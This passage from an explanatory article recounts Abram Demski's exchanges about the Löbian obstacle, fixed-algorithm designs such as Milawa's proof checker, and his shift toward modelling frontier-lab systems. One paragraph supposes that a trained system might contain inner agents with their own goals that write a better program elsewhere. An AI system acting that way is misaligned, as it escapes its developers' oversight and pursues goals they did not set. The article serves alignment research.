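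Designers could avoid some of the problem by keeping one part of the system fixed. A comment under Fallenstein's reply gives the example of Milawa, a theorem prover that starts with a small proof checker. A user can replace the checker with one that accepts proofs in a more powerful language, but must first prove that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could accept. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the code that makes the replacement never changes, so nobody has to prove anything about it.

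The comment suggests that such an arrangement could keep an AI system reliable while it helps programmers with low-level tasks. The arrangement is much less suitable for an AI system that acts in the world, because it treats part of the system as if the world couldn't affect it and ties the system to a single architecture.

A reader proposed something similar when Demski advertised for collaborators in late 2024. The reader thought the Löbian obstacle might matter for an AI system that rewrites itself completely, but preferred research that assumes the top-level learning algorithm stays fixed, even though what it learns could become very powerful. The reader thought current deep learning fits this assumption.

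Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought probabilistic tiling results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked much less suspicious. He also preferred proving safety properties of a whole system to proving that every action is safe. He still expected arguments like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents, perhaps using Payor's lemma, a related result, instead of Löb's theorem.

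He then asked how anyone could be confident that a system with a fixed algorithm wasn't improving itself in some other way. The reader suggested looking for arguments about what the algorithm would converge to. Demski answered that useful learning systems would take too long to converge. If people don't understand the algorithm that training has produced, they can't rule out that it contains inner agents, which are parts with their own goals and opinions about self-improvement. Such an agent might write a better program elsewhere even if the learning algorithm never changed.

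The reader replied that good guarantees would show that any badly aligned parts were too limited to do this, but doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades. So a fixed algorithm removes the need for one kind of self-trust, but people still have to find out what goals it has learned.

### Few researchers and a change of direction

In the same advertisement, Demski conceded that tiling results were still a long way from being realistic enough to give concrete advice that wasn't already obvious. He also conceded that extremely few people worked on the approach, and that he knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it. He put this down partly to timelines, since researchers who expect powerful AI soon have less reason to choose work that may take many years to become useful.

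But he hoped to develop safety criteria and designs that many researchers could agree on and that might reach commercial AI systems, perhaps through regulation.

His MATS profile says that he has since given decision theory a lower priority to model something "incrementally closer to what happens in frontier labs". His question about the two logical inductors is part of this change. If the work goes well, he expects it to produce relevant advice for engineers, including those who work on large language models.
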